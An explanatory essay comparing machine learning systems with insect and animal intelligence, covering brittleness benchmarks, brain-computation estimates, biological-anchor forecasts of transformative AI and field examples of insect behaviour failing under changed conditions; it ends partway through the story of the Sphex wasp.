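# Comparing machine learning systems with insect and animal intelligence

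## The claim, the reply and the terms of the dispute

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program acquires an ability from examples or from trial and error, without a programmer writing out the rules. Its systems do some things far better than people and can barely do others. This makes progress hard to measure, so many researchers compare the systems with animals, often insects. In one trip, a foraging bee has to find food, keep its bearings, avoid danger and update its choices from experience. HaDi MaBouDi of the University of Sheffield wrote in May 2026 that it does this with around a million neurons. By some estimates, certain machine learning models already use about as much computation as a bee's brain, which raises the question of whether they are also about as intelligent as a bee.

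### The argument and two replies

The sceptical answer is that they are nowhere near. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, gave the case for it perhaps its fullest statement. The 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers who signed it pointed out that programs able to beat anyone at chess could not walk to the shelf and set up the board, that no machine could build a nest or forage for berries, and that no learning method then in use came close to the flexibility of most animals. They wrote of mice and of "simple animals". Pushed down to insects, the reasoning runs:

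1. Biological intelligence is flexible and robust, even in an insect.
2. Machine learning systems are narrow and brittle.
3. A narrow and brittle system does not approach a flexible and robust one, however well it performs its own task.
4. So machine learning systems do not approach biological intelligence, even at the level of an insect.

The examples date from 2022 and some are outdated, but the view persists. Yann LeCun, one of the 27, told an audience in April 2026 that systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

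One reply is that insects are neither flexible nor robust. On this view, small brains are narrow and brittle too, and people overlook this because they mostly watch animals in surroundings that suit them. If that is right, the argument's first premise is false and there is one less reason to rank machines below insects, but it doesn't follow that machines can do what insects do.

The other reply is that "approach" makes sense only if bees, people and programs can all be placed on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that such a scale exists. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. To reduce this to one number, someone has to list the kinds of task, weight them and combine the scores. Two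 schemes that are about equally plausible might give the same system very different scores. Melanie Mitchell had made a related complaint at a workshop summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). Her list of common fallacies about AI included the assumption that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a person's.

This objection applies equally to the sceptic's claim that machines are below insects and the enthusiast's claim that they have passed insects and are on the way to mice. It still allows some comparisons. If one system does everything another does at least as well, and more besides, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Real pairs seldom meet this condition, since each usually does something the other can't (a fly can't play chess, for example), but Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves grant that chess programs and self-driving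 cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. So the sceptic can drop the word "approach" and say instead that machines cover fewer kinds of task than an insect does and cope worse with change, two claims that can be checked separately.

### Narrow and brittle

A system is narrow if it can do only one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program is narrow because nothing in it would help it find its way across town. Animals can also have narrow skills. A bat's sonar is very good for locating things in the dark but has little other use.

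A system is brittle if it fails badly after a small or irrelevant change in the situation. Zador and colleagues describe programs that learn to beat people at the video game *Breakout* but fail badly when somebody slightly alters the rules, or even a few pixels on the screen. Insects can be brittle too. A mayfly recognises water by the polarised light its surface reflects, so it will lay its eggs on a dry asphalt road.

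The reply that small brains are no better than machines is initially stronger on brittleness than on narrowness. The mayfly is a good example of brittleness, since its mistake is as bad as anything a game-playing program does. The bat is a weaker example of narrowness, because only its sonar is narrow. It also feeds, mates and looks after its young, whereas the chess program only plays chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the cognitive strengths of animal species are often narrow, but an animal needs many of them to stay alive.

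People often use "narrow" and "brittle" as if they meant the same thing. *AI and Brittlenss* (sic), a set of teaching notes from Middlesex University, describes brittleness as the breakdown of a system built for a restricted domain when it goes beyond that domain, and adds that "People aren't brittle." By that definition, every narrow system is brittle. It seems better to keep the terms separate, because a pocket calculator is extremely narrow but not brittle.

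Not every failure in unusual conditions is a case of brittleness. MaBouDi mentions a driverless Waymo taxi that drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio in April 2026, after which the company recalled about 3,800 vehicles for a software fix. Because water across the road is relevant to driving, the incident is better described by the broader term distribution shift, which means a difference between the conditions that shaped a system and those it now encounters.

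A system can also be broad but brittle, and in 2026 this describes large language models better than "narrow" does. Engineers train these large neural networks first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, covers "general-purpose" AI, which CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes as models that perform a wide range of tasks. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on mathematical olympiad questions in 2025 and finished some programming jobs that would take a person several hours, but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* lists counting objects and reasoning about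 physical space among these.

Being unable to count objects is a gap in a system's range. Testing for brittleness requires keeping the task the same and changing something that should not matter. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) did this with standard test questions by adding typing errors, stray spaces and odd characters, splitting and merging words, and paraphrasing. Human and machine judges checked that the right answer stayed the same. Average performance fell by as much as about 21%. Small models had the largest drops, but large commercial models also did worse. Over six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful kind of word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. These figures may well make the sceptic's case look stronger than it is, because both are 2025 models that their makers have since replaced,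 and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

Romanou and colleagues also turn brittleness into a number. They mark each answer right or wrong for every question in every wording, and split the variance of the marks into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others (V_item) and a part that comes from the same question going right in one wording and wrong in another (V_prompt). Brittleness is the share of the latter:

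brittleness = V_prompt / (V_item + V_prompt)

For some models it came to as much as half, but each question was run only once, so some of that may be random variation in the model's output. A high score means that wording explains the model's errors, but those errors may be few. For example, a model that answers 100 questions in ten wordings each, and slips exactly once on ten of the questions, is right 99% of the time. Its brittleness is still 0.91, because nearly all of its errors come from wording. The definition used here requires bad failure, and an average loss of six or nine points is mild by that standard, although a person who gets a wrong answer because of a typing mistake loses the whole answer.

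It is also hard to tell what has failed. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) notes that when a small change to a problem makes an answer go wrong, the ability under test may be brittle, or some surrounding skill may have failed. A model may misread a garbled sum and still be able to add. Similarly, a bee that flies to the wrong target may have recognised the right one. Psychologists distinguish performance, what a subject does in a given test, from competence, what it is able to do, and a single failure shows only how the subject performed.

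### What to compare training with

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each one by the strength of its connection, adds up the products and passes on a result. The connection strengths are the network's parameters, which usually start out random. To train a network to name pictures, engineers give it a labelled picture and measure how far its answer is from the label. The training program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have reduced the error, and changes each one by a small step in that direction. It repeats this process a huge number of times, picture by picture. In reinforcement learning, a reward such as points in a game takes the place of the label. The *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* describes the result as a big curve fitted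 to a large set of data, and says that such models struggle to adapt to novelty. Engineers commonly freeze the parameters after training.

An animal's behaviour takes shape on three timescales. Evolution works over many generations, as genes that lead to more successful nervous systems spread. During development, from egg to adult, those genes and the conditions the animal grows up in produce a brain that already has a good deal of structure. Learning happens within a life, when experience changes the synapses, the connections through which one neuron influences another. Zador and colleagues stress that animals start life with most of the skills they need or pick them up quickly from limited experience.

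The comparison depends heavily on what training is taken to correspond to. If it corresponds to learning within a life, machines look far worse than bees, since a bee needs only a few experiences to learn that a new colour or scent predicts food, and a network starting from random parameters needs vastly more. If it corresponds to evolution and development together, the trained network is the counterpart of a bee on its first flight, and the relevant measure is how many examples each needs from there to learn something new. Machines do much better on that comparison, which also counts the bee's many generations of ancestors as part of its training.

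Neither match is exact. Natural selection passes on genes, which contain no list of synapse strengths, whereas training sets every parameter directly. A language model also trains on what people have already learned and written down, and nothing in a bee's ancestry resembles that. Whichever match one picks, one has to apply it consistently when judging brittleness. Anyone who excuses the mayfly because its ancestors never met asphalt should also excuse a network that fails on images unlike any in its training data.

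The choice also causes trouble in practice. In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, guicost points out that developers control what a model has seen, while nobody knows how much relevant knowledge evolution has given a bee. Bees could be tested only on tasks their ancestors never faced, but there is no reason to expect their brains to be good at those. For example, guicost estimates that people use a few quadrillion times more computation than a desktop computer to add two numbers. guicost settles for a task in between, recognising categories of pictures from very few examples, and admits that this choice is debatable.

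### Three meanings of "as intelligent as an insect"

Somebody who says that a machine is as intelligent as an insect may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is equal performance on one task. For example, a program may pick out a type of flower as accurately as a bee does. This claim is the easiest to test, but it implies very little else, since by the same standard a calculator is far above human level at arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing conclusions about a system's overall capacities from either success or failure on a test of one of them.

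A stronger claim is that a machine can perform as wide a range of tasks as an insect. This could mean that it does as many kinds of task or that it does the same ones. A large language model plausibly meets the first condition, so far as anyone can count kinds of task, but it cannot meet the second because it has no body. Zador and colleagues had the second meaning in mind when they proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal, whether a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. In 2022 they judged that no system was close to passing.

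The remaining claim is that the machine's internal workings produce behaviour in the same way an insect's do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish a system that acts like a human from one that does so by the same mechanisms. Artificial neural networks resemble brains in that both consist of simple units that act in parallel and learn from data, but Granger, in an essay for the OECD, calls the overlap surprisingly small. This may not matter for many purposes. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) argues that a machine need not resemble a brain to be adaptive, just as it need not consist of biological neurons. Conversely, a faithful copy of an insect's wiring might still behave wrongly if it left out something that the wiring diagram does not show.

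Much of the dispute comes from confusing performance on one task with the range of tasks a system can perform. Evidence that machines have reached the level of insects has often concerned a single task, while sceptics usually have the range in mind, so both sides can be right.

The answer has mattered mainly for what it might imply about the future of AI. Some forecasters estimate from the size of the human brain how much computing power a machine would need to match us, and they use insects to test this method. If a machine with an insect's computing power can do what an insect does, perhaps one with a human's can do what a human does. When guicost put the bee comparison into a forecasting model of this kind, the median date for transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) moved from 2050 to 2035, though guicost recommended a much smaller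 revision. LeCun expects slower progress because machines have trouble dealing with the physical world. He thinks that in five years the field might at best be convinced it is on a good path to human-level intelligence.

Equal performance on one task is not enough to support the forecast from insects. Rohin Shah, commenting on guicost's post, objected that we should expect a model trained for a single task to do it with less computation than an animal that evolved to do many, so the comparison made machines look more efficient than they are. He guessed that correcting for this would change the result by a factor of about 50.

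## Counting neurons, synapses and operations

Whether a model is about the size of a bee's brain depends on what is counted. Some people compare the number of synapses in a brain with the number of parameters in a network. Others estimate how much arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to behave as the brain does, and compare that with the arithmetic the model does. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single operation such as an addition or multiplication on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number done each second. As far as anyone knows, brains don't do arithmetic of this kind, so a FLOP/s figure for a bee is an estimate of the computing power needed to imitate its brain.

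### Synapses and parameters

If one parameter does roughly the work of one synapse, the two counts belong in the same column.

| | Neurons | Synapses or parameters | Where the second figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | about 7,000 | wiring map, 1986 |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | about 50 million | FlyWire wiring map, 2024 |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | about 1 billion | estimate |
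| Mouse | 70 to 100 million | 70 billion to 1 trillion | 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, as in people |
| Human | about 86 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion | estimate |
| GPT-3 (2020) | – | 175 billion | developer |
| PaLM (2022) | – | 540 billion | developer |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | – | 1 trillion, of which 32 billion work on any one piece of text | developer |

The worm and human figures come from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*. Only the worm and fly synapse counts are based on wiring maps, and the mouse figure is little more than the result of a multiplication.

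By this measure, GPT-3 is comparable to a mouse. A half-joking unit, the beepower, equals one billion parameters, which makes GPT-3 a 175-bee model, comparable to a hedgehog, and PaLM roughly a chinchilla. The unit's billion comes from multiplying about 140,000 neurons in the bee's mushroom bodies (paired structures central to learning and memory) by 7,000 synapses each, a figure for human neurons. guicost also used one billion, from a 2001 review by Randolf Menzel and Martin Giurfa, but as the total for the whole brain. Since the mushroom bodies hold only about a third of the bee's neurons, the two estimates can agree only if both are very rough.

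A parameter probably holds only a little more information than a synapse, even though a computer can store a parameter to many decimal places. The estimates Carlsmith cites for one synapse range from under one bit (a bit is a single yes-or-no choice) to about five bits, and engineers can often reduce parameters to eight or even four bits without much loss of performance.

A bigger difference is how often each connection is used. GPT-3 uses every parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, whereas a synapse acts mainly when a signal arrives. Kimi K2 is somewhere in between, since it sends each token through only a small part of the network. The parameter count alone isn't enough to decide whether Kimi K2 should count as 1,000 bees, based on all its parameters, or 32, based on those it uses for each token.

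### Operations per second

Counting operations is an attempt to deal with this. Carlsmith wrote his report for the grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method starts from how neurons signal. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, a spike, along its fibre. When the spike reaches a synapse it usually pushes the voltage of the next neuron slightly up or down, and if that voltage crosses a threshold, the next neuron fires too. A simulation therefore has to work out the effect of each spike at each synapse, and whether each neuron fires:

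FLOP/s = (synapses × firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

The firing rate is the average number of spikes per second. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 for human neurons, largely because spikes use a lot of energy. By one estimate, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. A synaptic event takes one FLOP if all that matters is adding the synapse's strength to the neuron's voltage. He allowed up to 100 FLOPs in case the synapse's timing and chemistry also matter.

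The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. An integrate-and-fire model, which adds up inputs and fires at a threshold, takes roughly 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million. guicost used a range of 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron, with 10,000 in the middle, and assumed that a bee's neurons behave like a person's. In the table below, 10⁸ means 1 followed by eight zeros. The fly's totals come from putting the FlyWire counts into the same formula.

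| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate (per second) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bee: synapses | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| Bee: neurons | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| **Bee: total** | **2 × 10⁸** | **1.3 × 10¹⁰** | **1.1 × 10¹²** |
| **Fly: total** | **2 × 10⁷** | **1.6 × 10⁹** | **1.4 × 10¹¹** |

The central estimate for a bee is 13 billion FLOP/s, about eight times the figure for a fly. The high estimate for the bee is more than 5,000 times the low one, so two models could differ a thousandfold in the computation they use and both be described as having "bee-level" computing power.

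Better cell counts would barely narrow the range of estimates. The bee's one million neurons is a round number, and if the true count were only 600,000, the central total would fall from 13 billion to 9 billion. The number of operations per neuron is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, and these operations make up about three-quarters of the bee's central total and nine-tenths of the fly's. The assumed firing rate may also be too low for insects. guicost notes evidence that smaller animals see the world at a finer time resolution, which suggests faster signalling. At ten spikes a second, the bee's total would be about eight times higher.

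The formula also has no separate term for learning, or for chemicals that spread through the brain and change how whole groups of neurons respond. Carlsmith thought it plausible that these would not add enough to change his range for the human brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match human performance, given the right software. He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge to see whether you have enough for a new one. The count might show that 100,000 bricks will do, but a better design may need far fewer.

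The condition about software is hard to meet, as the roundworm shows. On the central figures, its 302 neurons are equivalent to about 3 million FLOP/s. A single graphics chip in 2020 could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, enough for some 30 million worms. Biologists had had the worm's wiring map for more than 30 years by then, but they didn't know enough about how its neurons behave to simulate them well. Stephen Larson, who works on the simulation project OpenWorm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

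For language models, operations per second also depend on how fast an engineer chooses to run the model. GPT-3 does about two FLOPs per parameter for each token. At ten tokens a second, that is 3.5 trillion FLOP/s, the equivalent of about 270 bees, and at one token a second it is about 27 bees. Kimi K2, a much more capable model, comes to about 49 bees at ten tokens a second. It has nearly six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does less than a fifth as many operations per token. Since parameter counts and operation counts can rank two language models so differently, it is hard to put much trust in either when comparing a model with an insect.

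### From a brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used numbers like these to forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, she treated computing power as the key bottleneck to progress. She could therefore estimate when TAI would arrive by estimating when developers could afford enough computation.

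She began with the computation needed to run a transformative model, for which her central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, roughly what the human brain might need. Training costs far more than running, because a model has to go through a huge number of examples:

training FLOP = FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples

Larger models need more examples. The number of seconds per example depends on the horizon, Cotra's term for how long it takes to find out whether the model did well. For instance, a 10¹⁶ FLOP/s model that learns from 10¹⁴ one-second examples needs 10³⁰ FLOP, or 3,600 times as much if each example lasts an hour. She then projected spending on computing, the price of computation and improvements in algorithms to estimate when developers would be able to afford the training.

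One of Cotra's anchors was the computation that a human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, this is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. Cotra raised the estimate a great deal, on the grounds that human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, but still gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. Another anchor was the total computation done by animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution, nearly all of it by tiny worms. Her weighted mixture of anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the archive page *Ajeya Cotra*.

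Comparisons with insects test the first step, the assumption that a model needs about as much computation as a brain of similar ability. Cotra argued that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation, which would make the ratio of machine to brain computation roughly one to one at similar ability.

guicost put this to the test on a single task and found that a machine matched the bees with about a thousandth of the computation. Applying the same rate to people would cut Carlsmith's range to between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. guicost's more cautious revision put Cotra's median at 2045. Overall, guicost thought the result gave the method some support, since a factor of a thousand is comparable to the uncertainty in the estimates for brains.

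That seems a little generous. With a 5,000-fold range for the bee alone, only an enormous mismatch could have counted against the method.

### Can one unit stand for one neuron?

Some critics reject the comparison between individual artificial and biological neurons. Artificial networks descend from a model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that this framework is "complete rubbish" and that nervous systems aren't wired that way at all.

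To measure the gap between biological and artificial neurons, David Beniaguev and colleagues fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from the cerebral cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. An accurate match required a network of about seven layers with 128 channels in each, though their 2021 published version gives the depth as five to eight layers. Carlsmith calculated that the network needs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell.

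That is more than the central estimate for an entire bee brain. If each neuron in a bee's brain took that much computation to imitate, the whole brain would need 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, well above Carlsmith's favoured figure for a human brain. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

There are good reasons not to accept these totals. Most of the difficulty in predicting the neuron's spikes came from NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the receptors' effects from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. A result about a cell from the mammalian cortex also may not carry over to insect neurons. The researchers thought a smaller network might be enough, and it is far from clear that reproducing what a brain does requires predicting every spike so exactly. Carlsmith adds that needing a powerful system to predict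 something, such as a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, doesn't make the thing itself equally powerful.

He also reports an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, that the shape of a neuron limits how much it can compute. Inputs arrive along branching fibres called dendrites, and each branch may transform the sum of its own inputs before passing it on. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes one FLOP and a transformation takes ten. A neuron that adds all its inputs and transforms the total needs 1,010 FLOPs. A neuron with ten branches, each transforming the sum of its own 100 inputs, needs 1,120, including the FLOPs to add the ten results and transform their total. Because dendrites can't have more branch points than inputs, branching can raise the total at most about elevenfold.

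The argument is weaker here than it looks, because it compares two models that both update every input at every moment, while the bee formula counts operations for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the dendritic branches need updating a thousand times a second whether or not anything arrives, they could still multiply the number of operations by a hundred or more. Carlsmith considered dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty in the computation needed for firing decisions, and insect estimates based on the formula have the same uncertainty.

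### Training and the exchange rate

A commenter on guicost's post objected that it compared the computation used to run the two systems, when most of the computation in machine learning goes into training. For example, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture, less than the central estimate for a bee's brain in one second. Training the classifier took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more than labelling one picture.

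A summer worker bee lives for around six weeks, and its brain would perform about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in that time. By this estimate, training ResNet-152 took as much computation as about 200 bee lifetimes, and training GPT-3 took as much as about 2 million. If evolution counts as training, though, the bee required more computation than either model. A single line of ancestors, one a year for 100 million years and each doing as much computation as a worker, comes to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 50 times GPT-3's training. Natural selection worked on whole populations, so the true figure would be far higher.

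Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objected in 2021 to the idea of an exchange rate. He argued that brains and computers use computation as differently as they use energy, so matching a brain's FLOP/s is no more informative than matching its power supply. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI by asking when engineers will be able to supply a computer with 20 watts.

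Comparing machines with bees lets us measure the difference between them and correct for it only if the correction is fairly stable from task to task. On guicost's figures, the correction is a factor of about a thousand for recognising a category of picture (or 20 with Rohin Shah's adjustment) and a few quadrillion for adding two numbers. This variation makes Yudkowsky's objection look strong. The numbers still have a more modest use, which is to show that a certain amount of computation is enough for a brain's abilities, provided somebody finds the right program.

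### What fits in a genome

Much of what an insect can do is innate, so its genome must encode those abilities in some form. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, pointed out in 2019 that the human genome is far too small to hold a list of the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 billion bits. The list would need about 600,000 times that much space, even without the strength of each synapse.

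The limit is much looser for small animals. A list of the worm's connections would take about 60,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million. The fly's list would take about 900 million bits, and its genome holds roughly 300 million, but a more compact list might fit because several synapses often join the same two neurons. The bee's list would be about 40 times too long for its genome. All these genomes also have to encode the rest of the animal.

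Zador concluded that genomes must contain rules for wiring a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which, and that these rules let animals learn quickly or act without learning at all. A bee's rules have to fit into about 500 million bits, far less than GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up. The size of the genome doesn't limit how clever innate behaviour can be, because a short rule can produce a very large and useful pattern of wiring. Cotra based one anchor on this idea, supposing that a transformative model might need only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is about 750 million and fewer than the number of synapses in a bee's brain.

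### How the forecast fared

Cotra's median now looks late to many people who follow the field, and she had moved it to 2040 by 2022. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a February 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, examines where the forecast went wrong. It relies on John Crox's 2025 review, which checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data collected by Epoch.

The key quantity in the model is "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Between 2020 and 2025 it grew about 10.7-fold a year, which put it at more than 200 times the forecast level after five years. Their forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close. The main error was in algorithms, which became about three times more efficient each year, while the forecasts assumed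 a gain of about 30%.

Cotra relied mostly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The blogger nostalgebraist mentioned the same weakness briefly while making a different criticism. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

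The brain estimates contributed little to the error. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, keeping only the anchor based on the human brain, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. The essay counts this in the method's favour but allows that it may have been luck. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, and according to the essay, none has appeared. But he had also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody found something better, and his timing looks more accurate than hers.

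None of this confirms the conversion between brain and machine computation. The revised date of 2030 is still in the future, and so far it agrees only with other people's expectations. Rapid growth also makes the forecast less sensitive to mistakes about brains. If effective compute rises 10.7-fold a year, a hundredfold error in the amount required moves the date by only about two years, yet the same error is enough to change a given model's estimated computing power from that of a fly to that of several bees.

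## Animals that fail when their surroundings change

The sceptic's first premise was that biological intelligence is flexible and robust, even in an insect. Testing this requires watching insects rather than counting their neurons. Field biologists have described many animals doing something useless or fatal after a small change in their surroundings. The claim that small brains are as brittle as machines rests mostly on these cases.

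### Following the wrong cue

The jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* lives in the dry parts of Australia. Females are large and can't fly, so males search for them from a metre or two above the ground, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. In *Beetles on the bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz reported that males were trying to mate with beer bottles. When the two entomologists set out bottles on open ground, six males mounted them. All six stayed until the researchers removed them, one even while ants bit its genitals, as WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) recounts. The bottles were dry, so beer wasn't the attraction. Gwynne and Rentz suspected that the males were attracted by the colour of the glass and the small bumps on it, which reflect light much as the dimples on a female's wing cases do.

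The mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt make a more harmful mistake. Light reflected off a smooth, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally, and mayflies use this polarised light to find water. In the past, a large surface near a stream that reflected light this way was water, but asphalt does it too. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, watched six species swarm, mate and lay eggs on a road beside a Hungarian creek. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all those she lays on the road die.

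To find out what attracted the mayflies, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the asphalt and counted how many landed on a ten-centimetre square in 30 seconds. At the peak of one evening, 166 landed on shiny black plastic and none on white plastic or aluminium foil. Matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic but attracted almost none, so darkness alone didn't explain the difference. The light reflected from the black plastic was 55% polarised, compared with 31% for dry asphalt and 9% for the cloth. Mayflies also ignored the black plastic when the researchers held it upright, which made the polarisation vertical. Mayflies netted and released over another sheet flew back to the black plastic.

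Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, argue that insects circle lamps because the light upsets a reflex that normally keeps them upright. A flying insect needs to know which way is up, but most of its senses other than sight tell it how fast it is rotating, not how far it has tilted. For as long as insects have flown, the sky has been the brightest thing in view, even at night, so most of them keep their backs turned to the brightest area. Near a lamp, the insect tilts until its back faces the light. Its wings push in a nearly fixed direction relative to its body, so part of its lift now pulls it sideways towards the lamp, and its path bends into a circle. If it is flying away, the tilt makes it climb steeply and stall. If it passes over the lamp, it flips upside down and dives.

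The researchers filmed wild insects in Costa Rica and, in a laboratory, glued tiny reflective markers to moths and dragonflies to record how they tilted. Four species averaged between 0.79 and 0.84 on a scale where 1 means the back points straight at the lamp and −1 means it points straight away. One of the dragonflies scored 0.17 in the dark. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp, which counts against the old idea that they head for it as an escape route. When the researchers switched from one lamp to another, the insects reversed their direction of circling in 25 of the 37 recordings in which they went on to orbit the second lamp. This counts against another old theory, that insects mistake the lamp for the moon and steer by it, because they should then keep it on the same side. The insects flew normally when the light was shone onto a sheet overhead, so that it resembled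 the sky, but a lit sheet on the ground made them tumble and crash.

Insects trapped by artificial light can die of burns or exhaustion, and their gatherings attract predators, according to *A review of the effects of artificial light at night*.

An animal can also fail by following its neighbours. Army ants are nearly blind and keep together by touch and by a scent trail that each ant reinforces as it walks. In 1944 the American psychologist T. C. Schneirla described a group that had lost contact with the rest of its colony. Its trail had closed into a ring, and the ants walked round it until most had died.

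The beetles, mayflies and lamp-trapped insects are all brittle, because the changes around them didn't alter the task. The right place for the mayflies to lay eggs was still the creek, which ran within five metres of the Hungarian road, and a lamp doesn't change which way is up. The ants are a less clear case, since losing the colony matters a great deal to an ant.

### Exaggerated stimuli

Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who helped found the scientific study of animal behaviour in the wild, showed that animals can respond more strongly to an artificial cue than to the real one. A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. In Tinbergen's tests, chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers, which are wading birds, tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. Male grayling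 butterflies chased paper females more eagerly when the paper was darker than any real female.

Biologists call these supernormal stimuli. The usual explanation is that natural selection can shape a preference only over the range of things that animals encounter. If birds never encounter eggs too large to hatch, those that prefer the largest egg they can find do well, and selection sets no upper limit on the preference.

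Van Den Berg (2021), in *This beetle’s misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, describes the jewel beetle's interest in bottles as "supernormal" too. This may be right, but six males landing on bottles show only that bottles attract them. To show that males prefer bottles to females, someone would have to offer them both. There is slightly more reason to apply the word to the mayflies' road, because the smooth parts of the asphalt reflected strongly and evenly polarised light, while ripples, stones and shade made the polarisation of the creek patchy. Mayflies seem to recognise water only by polarisation, so the road may have seemed more like water to them than the creek did.

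### The wasp that starts again

The most famous story about rigid behaviour in insects is about the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves it a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that a wasp had once done this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. He compared the behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer.

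The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted the passage in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for 30 years. In *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, he used it to illustrate the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously. Many other authors repeated the story as fact.

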